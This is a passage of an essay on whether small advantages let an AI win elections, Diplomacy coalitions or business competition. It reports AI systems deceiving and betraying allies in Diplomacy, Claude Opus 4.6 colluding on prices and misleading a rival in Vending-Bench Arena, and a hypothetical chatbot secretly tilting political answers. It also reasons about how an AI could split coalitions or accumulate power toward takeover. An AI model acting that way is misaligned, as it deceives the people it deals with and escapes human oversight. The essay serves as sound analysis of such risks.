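| Most persuasive AI | 15.9 points | 0.88% | 38% | 0.054 points | 50.7% |
| No fading | 13 points | 0.88% | 100% | 0.115 points | 51.5% |
| A tenth of voters reached | 13 points | 10% | 38% | 0.5 points | 57% |
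| Half of voters reached | 13 points | 50% | 38% | 2.5 points | 80% |
| Presidential candidates | 2 points | 0.88% | 38% | 0.007 points | 50.1% |

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, but some can grow much more than others. Using the most persuasive AI in the 2025 estimate would multiply the gain by about 1.2, preventing all fading by 2.6, and talking to every voter by 113. Reach therefore matters most. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about online content in general.

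### Winning attention

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterms used text messages to try to reach more voters. A person usually writes the first text, and an AI takes over if the voter replies. One firm told NPR (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026) that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation per hundred texts, close to the rate for the Meta advertisements. A Cleveland voter who received up to five political texts a day told NPR that the texts made her "super, super annoyed".

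Chen and colleagues estimated that gaining a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising. But they assumed that chatbots are as effective in real life as in a paid survey, while videos keep only 1% of their survey effect, the lowest of 12 experts' guesses. With the median guess of 14%, gaining a vote with video costs about $7. Advertisers can also reach tens of millions of people in a month without waiting for anyone to reply.

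The companies that run popular chatbots already have the attention that campaigns have to buy. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that tilted its chatbot's answers, or an AI that did so without the company's knowledge, might reach half the electorate. The 80% in the table would still be too high, because participants in the experiments spent several minutes discussing a single issue, and few people ask a chatbot for that. Outsiders could also expose the tilt by asking the chatbot the same questions and publishing its answers. But this route deserves more concern than campaign texting, because it removes the tightest limit on the total effect.

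### Repeating the message

A second conversation can renew an effect that has faded, but the gains don't simply add up. If each conversation moves opinion by d points and a fraction k of any earlier movement survives until the next one, a long series of conversations builds up to

d / (1 − k).

If each conversation shifts opinion by 13 points (d) and 38% of that shift remains a month later (k), the total effect of monthly conversations levels off at 21 points. If nothing faded, twelve conversations would shift opinion by 156 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Even the 21-point estimate holds only if the twelfth conversation works as well as the first.

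This formula may underestimate the effect over long periods. If the effect faded at a constant 38% a month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, yet about 15% of the AI's effect was still there when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again. Part of the effect seems to last and could accumulate, but nobody has measured whether it does. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that a short article or video clip could affect opinions for up to a week, but concluded that testing whether repeated exposure has a cumulative effect would require an unrealistic number of participants.

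More messages can also move some people away from the position they promote. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People with a favourable view of scientific authority became more willing to support action, while those with an unfavourable view found the messages increasingly exhausting and became less willing.

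### Opponents with the same tools

If both campaigns use equally good AI and reach the same number of voters, their efforts should roughly cancel out. If one has a better model, it gains only from the difference in persuasiveness. In the experiment on college fees, the most persuasive model moved opinion by 22.4 points and the least persuasive by 18.8. Assuming the reach and fading in the first row of the table, that 3.6-point gap would shift the vote by 0.012 points.

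Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI texting faster than Democrats. That may give Republicans an edge for an election or two, but probably not for longer. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to restrict new data centres.

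Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access could shift power to the companies that supply the AI, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

Opponents can also try to discredit the chatbot. Telling people that they are talking to an AI has little effect. In the 2025 study of college fees, chatbots were equally persuasive whether they presented themselves as human or as AI. A reputation for bias is more damaging, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, which tested ChatGPT on people with mistaken beliefs about economics. A party that couldn't match its opponent's AI could therefore still make that AI less persuasive by convincing its own voters not to trust it.

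### Shared shocks and few elections

A recession, a war or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction, so their decisions are not independent like tosses of the 51% coin. If a million voters did decide independently, luck would typically move the result by only 0.05 points, and a party with an expected 50.1% of the vote would win about 98% of the time. With shared swings of 3 points, however, an electorate of any size is equivalent to only about 280 independent voters, by the formula for correlated decisions in the baseball section. The noise is then about 68 times the 0.044-point gain from the chatbot campaign, and the campaign gets only one attempt.

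Casinos and trading firms can wait for their luck to even out, but a party that gained half a point from AI in every election would need 144 elections before its total gain reached two standard deviations of luck. With an election every two years, that would take 288 years. Contesting hundreds of seats on the same day helps less than it seems, because a national swing affects all of them.

The party also couldn't tell from election results whether its method worked. It could learn faster by experimenting on voters during the campaign. Working America, the union-backed organisation that ran the Ohio canvass, did this in 2016 to find groups of voters open to persuasion. In a summary for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting. In the full study, they are cautious about this result because it relies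 on weaker comparisons than their experiments do.

Software can run such tests on a larger scale, but ballots are secret, so the campaign has to ask people how they voted. Detecting a half-point effect in a simple experiment would take answers from nearly 160,000 people in each of two groups. A campaign could much more easily measure which messages get replies, but those messages don't necessarily change votes.

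### When winning makes the next win easier

An AI might need to tip only the first election, because holding office can give the winner an edge in the next one. David Lee (2008) compared candidates who barely won US House elections with candidates who barely lost. Luck mostly decides such close races, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar. Winning raised a candidate's chance of winning the next election by 40 to 45 percentage points, partly because many losers did not run again. It also raised the party's next vote share by about 8 points, far more than the effect in any realistic row of the AI persuasion table.

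The incumbency advantage varies widely. Gary Jacobson (2015) found that in US House elections it had fallen to levels last seen in the 1950s, as more people voted for the same party in every race. In Brazil, Marko Klašnja and Rocío Titiunik (2017) found that a party that narrowly won a mayor's office tended to do worse at the next election than one that had narrowly lost.

Electoral gains do compound when winners change the rules in ways that help them win again. In 2010 the Hungarian party Fidesz won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats, enough to replace the constitution without any other party. It also rewrote the electoral law, and in 2014 it kept a two-thirds majority with only 45% of the vote. In Wisconsin, Republicans redrew the state's electoral districts after winning power in 2010. Two years later they won 60 of the 99 seats in the State Assembly with slightly less than half the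 vote.

### When winners lose again

Governments usually lose support while in office. Peter Nannestad and Martin Paldam found that the average government in established democracies loses a little over 2 points of the vote at the next election, about what an AI campaign would gain by reaching half of all voters. The president's party lost House seats in 20 of the 23 American midterm elections from 1934 to 2022. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, because people want less of a policy once the government has supplied more of it. This is also feedback control, and voters can vote a government out without knowing how it won.

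Term limits force some winners to leave office however popular they are, but the limits are not always effective. Mila Versteeg and colleagues (2020) found that, since 2000, about a third of presidents worldwide who reached the end of their permitted time tried to stay on. Courts seldom stopped them. When attempts failed, it was mostly because of widespread public opposition.

Wisconsin's supreme court did eventually strike down the map, but it took more than a decade. The new districts had no effect on elections for the court, which are statewide. A liberal judge won one in April 2023, and the court's new majority threw out the map that December. Republicans kept the Assembly in 2024 but fell to 54 seats. In Hungary, Fidesz held power for 16 years before the opposition party Tisza defeated it in April 2026. The electoral law that had enlarged Fidesz's majorities then enlarged Tisza's, which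 also reached two-thirds of the seats.

Reversal is more likely if the AI's only advantage is persuasion. Even a party with an 80% chance of winning each election has only an 11% chance of winning ten in a row. To keep power permanently, it would have to change the rules before its first defeat, and a narrow win seldom gives a party enough power to do that. Fidesz won by a wide margin in 2010, with more than twice the vote of any rival. Poland's Law and Justice party won only a narrow majority of seats in 2015. It took control of the constitutional court and public television but could not amend the constitution, and it lost its majority in 2023.

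An AI would have a further problem, because it can't hold the office itself. The candidate it helped would gain control of the police and the power to regulate AI, and might have no use for the AI after the election.

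## Diplomacy: opponents who can unite

In the board game Diplomacy, weaker players can join forces against a stronger one. Seven players each run a European power at the start of the twentieth century. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Each turn begins with private conversations in which players can promise anything, but the rules don't enforce promises. Then all players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time.

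Diplomacy has no dice, and every army or fleet is equally strong, so a unit needs support from a second unit to dislodge another. The supporting unit can belong to another player. Most powers start with only three units and have several neighbours, so a player whom nobody will help rarely makes much progress. Chess and two-player poker have no third player who could help.

### Cicero

In 2022 researchers at Meta built Cicero, the first program to match strong human players at the full game of Diplomacy, including its conversations. The poker program Pluribus had learned entirely by playing against itself, although this didn't guarantee that it would win with six players. The same approach failed in Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that an earlier program was superhuman in two-player versions but did badly among several people,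 because it played in ways its potential allies didn't expect. They therefore trained Cicero on records of human games, including about 12.9 million messages.

Cicero joined a planning module to a language model. The planner first predicted what every player would do, by assuming that each one tries to maximise

u − λD,

where u is the value of a strategy to that player, D measures how far the strategy departs from what people usually do in that position after that conversation, and λ sets the weight of habit. A high λ describes a player who follows custom, and a low λ one who calculates. The planner then chose Cicero's best action against these predictions, along with a likely action by its conversation partner that would suit Cicero. The language model turned this pair of plans into a message, such as a request for support in Bulgaria. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted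 the plan or gave away too much. Cicero planned again after every message it sent or received, which is feedback control applied to a conversation.

From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league and scored an average of 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. The gap between these averages slightly overstates Cicero's edge, because the scores in each game add up to 100% and a high score for Cicero lowers the average of the other six players. An even share among seven players is 14.3%, so Cicero's edge was 11.5 percentage points per game. The noise was at most 44 points, which it would have reached if one player had taken the whole score in every game. That is less than four times the edge, compared with 18 times for a good batter, so Cicero's edge was large.

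Cicero still fell well short of dominance. It won an eight-game tournament within the league but came second in the whole league among the 19 participants who played at least five games. It also seems to have been better at moving units than at talking. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that traced its success mainly to better strategy. Cicero judged a message only by its effect on the current turn's moves and did not consider how it would affect a relationship over the whole game.

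The league was also an easy test in one respect, because players could not see one another's usernames and nobody told them that a program was taking part. They could unite against whoever was ahead on the board, but not against Cicero for beating them in an earlier game. It is not known how Cicero would have done against six people who knew it was a program and feared it.

### How often language models keep agreements

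Duffy and colleagues had general-purpose language models play Diplomacy without special training. For four of the models, they used another language model to check whether each promise matched the next set of orders. On average, these models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. They broke 60–78% of promises to join an attack or support another player's unit, which are the promises a coalition most needs, but only 10–30% of promises to stay out of the way. These figures are rough, because they come from eight games per model and the automatic judges agreed on only 84% of a sample of messages.

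People are not obviously more reliable. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a four-player conquest game based on Risk, with private, non-binding negotiations. Unlike Diplomacy, the game uses dice and gives each player a secret objective. Forty people played a total of 82 games, each with one person against three language models, and the researchers then had models play from the same starting positions.

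| Player | Games won | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.5% | 65.4% |
| Average of six language models | 22.0% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 77.7% |

Negotiation mattered a great deal in this game. When the researchers stopped one model from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. When they told it to deceive others where necessary, its win rate rose to 32.7% against opponents without that instruction. This advantage would disappear if all four players lied equally well, because each would then win a quarter of the games.

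Evidence from Diplomacy itself is more mixed. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that human winners used more negotiation tactics, such as reassurance and shared information, than losers with the same number of supply centres. This may be partly because players with good prospects have more to talk about. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 model did markedly worse with negotiation than without it, apparently because the volume of messages overwhelmed it. O1 is now an old model, and newer ones probably cope better.

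### Strengths of 40, 30 and 30

A lead in Diplomacy is visible on the board and gives the other players a reason to unite against the leader. Duffy and colleagues found that relations between a power and its rivals usually got worse as it gained supply centres. Alex Duffy had earlier built a public version of the contest for the media company Every. In one of those matches, Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when OpenAI's o3 organised a secret coalition against it. To win over Gemini's ally, Claude Opus 4, o3 promised a four-way draw, which the contest's rules did not allow. It then eliminated Claude and won the game.

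Whether the strongest player wins can depend on whether the others unite. Suppose Anna has a strength of 40, Ben and Clara have 30 each, and the stronger side wins any fight. If Ben and Clara ally, they beat Anna by 60 to 40. If Anna persuades Clara to stay out, she beats Ben by 40 to 30 and can then attack Clara.

Whether she also beats Clara depends on what she gains from beating Ben. Suppose she loses 15 points of strength in the war with him. If she gains nothing from his defeat, she has 25 left and Clara can beat her. If she can use half of Ben's strength, she is back to 40 and beats Clara as well.

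Clara ought to see that she is next. She may still stay out, either because she hopes Ben will wear Anna down or because she fears what Ben would do after a joint victory. Staying out becomes more tempting with more players. If the same 60 points are divided among six players with 10 each, any five of them can beat Anna, so each would like to be the sixth, who is safe without fighting. If two of them stay out for this reason, the other four have only 40 points and cannot beat her.

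Deciding 2% better would hardly help Anna against a united opposition, because her 40 points would be worth 40.8 and she needs 60. Among seven equal powers, one would have to use its resources six times as well as the others to match all of them together. This partly answers the first section's question of whether a system slightly better than each of its opponents could handle all of them at once. In a direct test of strength it could not, so it would have to keep them from combining or grow large before they did.

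### Why states often fail to unite

Scholars of international relations have long argued that states behave like Ben and Clara at their best. According to balance-of-power theory, no world government protects states from one another, so they build up their own forces or form alliances against any state that threatens to dominate. Little's book on the subject reassesses four major texts. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) makes perhaps the boldest claim of the four, that balances tend to form even when no state wants one.

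Most of the evidence for the theory came from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) looked beyond modern Europe in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, using eight case studies that together cover more than 2,000 years. The table gives the outcome in the main systems they studied.

| System | Leading power | Outcome |
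|---|---|---|
| Near East, 900–600 BC | Assyria | A coalition checked it in 853 BC, but it later conquered most of the region |
| Greece, fifth century BC | Persia | About 30 cities united and drove it back, while many others stayed out or took its side |
| Mediterranean, around 200 BC | Rome | Greek states sought its help against nearer threats, and it came to dominate them |
| India, to 232 BC | Maurya Empire | It conquered most of the subcontinent |
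| China, 656–221 BC | Qin | It conquered all its rivals |
| Americas before the Spanish conquest | Aztecs and Incas | Each dominated its own region |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China | Most neighbours accepted its leading position |

Balancing failed so often that Wohlforth and colleagues rejected any theory in which international systems tend towards balance. They argued that it failed because states left the fighting to others, like the sixth player in the example, and were slow to recognise which state was the real danger. The Greek states that appealed to Rome in 201 and 200 BC, for example, were worried about Macedon and the Seleucid Empire, which were closer. Rivals also found it hard to copy the reforms that had made a leading state strong, because those reforms threatened powerful people at home.

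A conqueror could keep growing only if it could absorb what it took. Assyria became much more dangerous in the eighth century BC, when it began turning defeated kingdoms into provinces and moving their populations instead of collecting tribute and withdrawing. Qin put conquered land under appointed officials who taxed it and raised soldiers there. Conquerors that couldn't absorb territory tended to stop growing or fall apart, whether or not a coalition opposed them.

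These cases don't show that coalitions are useless. The researchers left out modern Europe, where the theory does best, and a system that ended in conquest may have been in balance for centuries first. China had several strong states for more than 400 years before Qin conquered the last of them. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a summary by someone who wrote a review essay on this research, concludes that the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory but might allow a weak one, in which states feel pressure to resist a leader but aren't guaranteed to succeed.

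This is the most encouraging evidence so far for the argument from small edges. Single parties have repeatedly overpowered all their neighbours, even though the neighbours were stronger together at the start. But the winners had armies, officials and territory that produced more of both, and conquest took generations. An AI would need some comparable way to absorb what it captures. Software can copy itself onto captured computers, which helps, but factories and power stations still need people who are willing to run them.

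### Gains too slow to notice

If a visible lead provokes a coalition, a party with a small edge might do better by growing slowly and in many places. The Chinese state of Qi, for example, made a sudden gain in 286 BC by annexing its rich neighbour Song. Within two years, five states, including Qin, had attacked Qi together and captured most of its cities. Qi never fully recovered, which removed one of Qin's main rivals.

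The kind of gain matters as well as its speed. Jack Levy and William Thompson studied about five centuries of European alliances and found that great powers often combined against the strongest land power but seldom against the strongest sea power. Sea powers gained wealth through fleets and trade without threatening to invade anyone. Diplodocus, another Diplomacy program from Meta, benefited from a similar effect in the version of the game without conversation. When it played Germany, it built fleets instead of the usual armies, which left its border with France weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that most French players still left it alone because a naval Germany didn't look like a threat to them.

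An AI can also fail to notice slow gains. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes a computer strategy game in which an AI agent had the best trade network on the map and allies on every border. Over about a hundred turns, French culture spread through all the cities, and the agent didn't recognise the danger until it could no longer stop the spread peacefully. The agent destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons, but France still won, by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

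But slow growth also gives opponents more time. In the earlier example, Anna starts with 40% of all strength and becomes unbeatable once she passes 50%. Suppose the others notice the danger when she reaches 45% and need three years to organise. If she gains two points a year at their expense, she has 51% by the time they are ready, which is too late to stop her. If she gains one point a year, she has only 48%, and together they can still beat her.

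So growing slowly helps only if opponents react to sudden changes and ignore the total. Luck makes it hard to tell whether small gains come from skill. If Anna gains one point in an average year and luck typically moves the result by three, her total gain takes 36 years to reach two standard deviations of luck, but she would expect to pass 50% after ten. Her rivals don't need proof of her skill, though. A neighbour with 48% of all strength is equally dangerous whether she got there by skill or luck, and in Diplomacy anyone can count her supply centres.

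Scattered gains are harder to count. A party that takes a little money in one market, some influence in another and a few contracts elsewhere may worry nobody, because each loser sees only its own small loss. Somebody has to combine these observations, which opponents can do by sharing what they know. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026), language models played a game in which a secret team tries to eliminate everyone else. The secret team carried out elaborate schemes, but the other models sometimes exposed them by comparing what each had seen. In the real world, tax offices, auditors and central banks do some of this work, although none of them currently adds up an AI's influence across every field.

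### Keeping opponents apart

A party that can't hide its lead may be able to stop its opponents from agreeing on a response. Qin and Persia both gained an edge this way, through negotiation more than battle. Qin bribed ministers in rival states and offered separate peace deals to break up alliances. Persia, after failing to conquer Greece, paid Sparta to fight Athens and later paid Athens and its allies to fight Sparta.

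A small edge in negotiation can have a large effect, because a coalition may need nearly all its members to succeed. The table shows the chance that the coalition against Anna, who has 40 points in the earlier example, is too weak to stop her, assuming each opponent decides independently whether to join.

| Chance that each opponent joins | Two opponents with 30 points each | Six opponents with 10 points each |
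|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 11% |
| 80% | 36% | 34% |
| 70% | 51% | 58% |
| 60% | 64% | 77% |

If Anna can use persuasion to lower each of six opponents' chance of joining the alliance from 90% to 80%, her chance of success triples. AI systems are already good at changing voters' minds, as the previous section described, but a government deciding whether to join an alliance has advisers and far more at stake. Opponents' decisions are seldom independent. When one state joins an alliance, the next has more reason to join, so an alliance that gains a few early members may quickly gain the rest.

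Direct tests with language models suggest that a leader whom everyone already distrusts would struggle to repair relations through negotiation. Duffy and colleagues set up a Diplomacy position in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave the model playing Turkey one round of negotiation to improve relations. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, but lying succeeded only 11% of the time, even though any improvement counted as success. A fake administrator's command succeeded 31% of the time. The small model that played the other six powers was probably easier to fool than experienced people would be.

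Deception also uses up trust. According to Alfaro, O3 kept false alliances going for more than 40 turns in Duffy's public matches, but nothing carried over from one match to the next. Cicero rarely lied outright. Zijlstra explains that when it was about to betray an ally, its filters rejected every honest message as harmful to its plan, so it stopped writing. It often apologised the next turn for missing the other player's message. People tended to accept this excuse once, but not when Cicero repeated it to them. This may be why some leading players say they can win without lying at all, as Carter (2026) reports in *Six Hours as a Weekend Dictator*.

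Staying friendly with opponents can also limit a power's gains. O3 stayed on good terms with other powers even when it had a large army, which is the skill a leader needs. It did clearly better than Kimi K2 when conversation was not allowed, but the two scored about the same when it was, even though Kimi was much less popular with the other powers. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. A party that keeps its opponents from uniting by being useful to them may have to give up some of the gains it wanted their goodwill for.

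Much also depends on whether the leader survives a failure. If Anna has a 19% chance of finding her opponents divided and can try ten times, she has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that her opponents don't learn from earlier attempts. Coalitions defeated Qin in 296 and 247 BC, but it kept its homeland behind the mountains and tried again. An AI that people could shut down after its first failed attempt would not have this advantage.

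## Companies: rivals with the same tools

A company's competitors can often keep up with it by hiring similar people and buying the same software, without having to form an alliance against it as Diplomacy players must. Barak and Edelman use this point to argue against an AI takeover in their 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They compare a firm whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers with a firm run entirely by AI, and expect the second to have little advantage, if any.

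### Short tasks and long strategies

Barak and Edelman expect AI to far outdo people at work whose results can be judged early, such as designing a bridge, where engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. They expect AI to have a much smaller lead at work such as setting a ten-year company strategy, which nobody can judge with confidence until the company has tried it.

Because business is chaotic, a sophisticated forecast that looks far enough ahead does no better than a simple rule of thumb, so an AI chief executive would gain little from plans too intricate for any human to follow. A board also couldn't check such a plan the way a person can check a chess program's queen sacrifice, by working through the possible replies, because business has no list of legal moves. The board would have to follow the plan on trust for years before seeing any benefit.

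Barak and Edelman argue that an AI takeover requires that a powerful AI with long-term goals exist, and that such AIs be so useful in several important fields that anyone relying on AIs with short-term goals falls far behind. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument and dispute the second.

They also argue that developers will mostly train AI on short tasks, because long ones give it little to learn from. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. About 60% of ten-step attempts succeed, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do. Training on short tasks would give people powerful tools without long-term goals of their own. People could use those tools to secure their computers against a hostile AI and to check its work, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding it.

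In the discussion that followed, Barak explained that he doubted only that an AI chief executive would dominate people the way chess engines do. He didn't expect it to be worse than a human one.

### How clever are chief executives?

Barak and Edelman reason that if fast information processing were the key to leading a company, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% of the population in cognitive ability. They cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests, collected by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, which range from 1 to 9 with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

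| Occupation (Swedish men) | Average score |
|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 |
| Mayors | 6.2 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 |
| Economists | 7.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 |

The table supports their argument less than they suggest. Heads of the largest companies score almost the same as lawyers. Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, and a large company presumably has to plan further ahead than a small one.

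*Are CEOs born leaders?*, a bigger study by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, confirms the claim about the top 0.1%. It used the same army tests, which nearly all Swedish men took at about 18, and its sample of 1.3 million men included 26,000 who later ran companies. The median head of a large company (at least $1.3 billion in assets) was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. Only 17% of large-company heads got the test's highest score, which covers the top 4% of men, so at least 83% of them were outside the top 0.1%.

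More intelligence could still be useful to a chief executive. Suppose that suitability depends equally on sixteen unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence, and that boards choose the most suitable person in every 10,000. The people they choose will be about four standard deviations above average in overall suitability, but only about one in intelligence. That is close to the Swedish figure, even though extra intelligence helps at every level in this example. Very intelligent people are rare, and most of them lack some of the other fifteen traits.

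The Swedish study gives some support to this explanation. An interviewer's rating of qualities such as persistence, initiative and emotional stability predicted who became a chief executive better than cognitive ability did. On a measure combining both with height, the median large-company head was in the top 5%. Pay and company size also rose almost in a straight line with these traits, with no sign of levelling off. But the relationship was loose, and the traits explained even less of the differences in how chief executives ran their companies.

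AI Impacts adds that finding good rules of thumb, and knowing when to use them, is difficult. The Swedish data cover only people, so they can't show what a mind far outside the human range would gain.

### Chaos and growth

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected that the essay misapplies chaos theory. The relevant mathematics describes systems that stay within a limited range, such as the weather. Such a system settles into a fixed pattern of probabilities, and information about its starting point eventually becomes useless. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries without settling into such a pattern, so a lead gained today may still matter decades from now.

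Suppose two companies start at the same size, but one makes better decisions and grows by 6% a year on average while the other grows by 5%. Luck moves their relative size by about 10% a year. After one year, the faster company has only a 54% chance of being ahead. After 50 years, its expected lead is about 60% and its chance of being ahead is 75%. The company with better decisions becomes more likely to be ahead as time passes, even though the exact sizes become harder to predict.

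Barak answered that one can separate the predictable part of such a system from the chaotic part. The predictable part may keep growing, but a simple rule describes it about as well as anything can. The chaotic part is noise in the long run, and complicated rules are more sensitive to noise than simple ones.

Suppose a planner relies on 21 yes-or-no facts and gets each one wrong 5% of the time. A simple plan might depend on whether most of the facts are true, which the planner will judge correctly about 86% of the time. An intricate plan might depend on whether the number of true facts is odd or even. The planner will do hardly better than a coin toss on that question, getting it right only 55% of the time, because one mistake reverses the answer.

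Barak's answer works well against intricate plans but poorly against small edges. "Grow slightly faster than the competition" is a very simple strategy. The difficulty is in the thousands of short-term decisions it requires, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest at those. Kosoy found Barak's answer unconvincing without a more rigorous statement. She also pointed out that some processes change much more slowly than others, so a planner can start with the slow ones and fit the faster ones to them.

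*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* observes that the argument from chaos would also seem to rule out successful human planning. Defenders of the argument can reply that people have already found most of the patterns worth finding, but this is doubtful for a large company. One commenter on the essay guessed that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, could read 1,000 pages of reports a day, nearly all of them summaries. An AI could read the company's original records, which contain tens of millions of times as much material, and might find patterns that no summary includes.

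### Winning with short plans

An AI that was poor at long-term planning could avoid it. One commenter suggested that such an AI would use its advantage in engineering to break into computers and build technology that people couldn't match. It could also collect money and influence without a definite plan, since both are useful for almost any goal.

A co-author of the essay asked why an AI would be more likely to gain a decisive advantage this way than a group of people using short-term AI. Such a group could also seek power, and rivals might stop either one with the same methods, such as coordination and the threat of retaliation. This is a good reply as long as the short-term AI serves the people who use it.

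Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on giving AI systems goals that people approve of, doubted that rivals with the same AI tools would stay evenly matched. If AI is much better than people at short tasks, people will need AI to detect and contain other AIs. But if many of these systems have harmful goals, the ones defending people might join the attackers. Two companies with identical software are therefore evenly matched only if neither one's software is working against its own company.

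### Shops run by AI

AI agents have begun to run small businesses, which gives some evidence about how well they handle months of connected decisions. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In this experiment, called Project Vend, the agent chose the stock, set prices and wrote to suppliers, while people filled the shelves. In about a month, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to customers who talked it into them, and didn't take an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15.

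In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the business used newer models and better tools and almost stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Anthropic had also added a second AI as chief executive, but this helped little. The second AI approved requests for lenient treatment, such as discounts, about eight times as often as it refused them.

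Customers could still exploit the agent if they tried. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal tested a similar shop in their newsroom and persuaded the agent to give its goods away, which left it more than $1,000 in debt.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench, in which every model manages the same vending machine. In the first edition, from early 2025, each model started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But all the models had runs that went badly wrong. In one, the agent decided to close the business, saw that the daily fee was still being charged, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

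A harder edition covers a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Newer models have since replaced both, but the results show how quickly long-run performance was improving and how far it still was from that estimate.

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, several models run vending machines in the same place. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices. When one rival asked for help finding suppliers, Claude recommended expensive ones and kept the cheap ones to itself. Andon Labs saw signs that the model knew the business was simulated, so it might have behaved differently in a real one. Still, the rivals agreed to raise prices when they could have competed by cutting them, so companies with the same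 tools don't necessarily compete away each other's profits.

### What better decisions are worth

In *CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025), Koren, Orban and colleagues estimated the value of a better human chief executive from records of all Hungarian companies between 1992 and 2022. Chief executives often stay for only a few years, so luck can make a mediocre one look excellent. To correct for this, they compared real changes of chief executive with imaginary changes at companies where the same person had stayed. A better chief executive raised the company's performance by about 3%, and a worse one lowered it by about 2%. The estimates concern day-to-day operations, because the researchers treated strategy as the owners' responsibility.

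A 3% improvement can raise profits by much more than 3%. A company with $100 of sales and $90 of costs makes a profit of $10. If it produces and sells 3% more at the same total cost, its profit rises to $13, a gain of 30%. But the improvement happens only once, so to keep pulling away from its rivals, the company has to invest the extra money well or find further improvements.

AI advice has so far had more mixed effects. Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran a five-month randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some got a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp, and the others got a standard business guide. On average, the AI made no difference to sales or profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15–20%, while those who had been doing badly lost about 8–10%. Successive versions of the paper give slightly different figures. The struggling owners seem to have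 asked about harder problems, for which the advice was less useful.

The Kenya trial shows that equal access to AI doesn't always produce equal results. Giving owners the same adviser widened the gap between strong and weak businesses, whereas in correspondence chess, access to the same engines led to almost nothing but draws. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might help both groups of businesses.

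### How long high profits last

A company with a lasting edge in its decisions should keep making unusually high profits, but few companies do. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French (2000) studied American companies and found that unusual profitability shrinks by about 38% a year. The table shows how this affects a company whose return on assets starts 10 percentage points above normal.

| Share of the advantage lost each year | Advantage after 5 years | Advantage after 10 years | Total of all yearly advantages |
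|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0.9 points | 0.1 points | 26 points |
| 20% | 3.3 points | 1.1 points | 50 points |
| 5% | 7.7 points | 6.0 points | 200 points |
| 0% | 10 points | 10 points | no limit |

At the measured loss rate of 38% a year, the company's total gain is worth only about two and a half years of its original advantage. If it reinvests everything, it ends up roughly a quarter larger than an average competitor that does the same, and then its lead stops growing. Reducing the yearly loss to 5% would help the company more than making its initial advantage seven times as large.

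The 38% is an average, and some companies do much better. Dennis Mueller's studies of long-run profits found that some companies' profits settle permanently above the norm. But when Robert Wiggins and Timothy Ruefli (2002) followed 6,772 American companies over 25 years, only about 5% clearly outperformed their industry for ten years or more.

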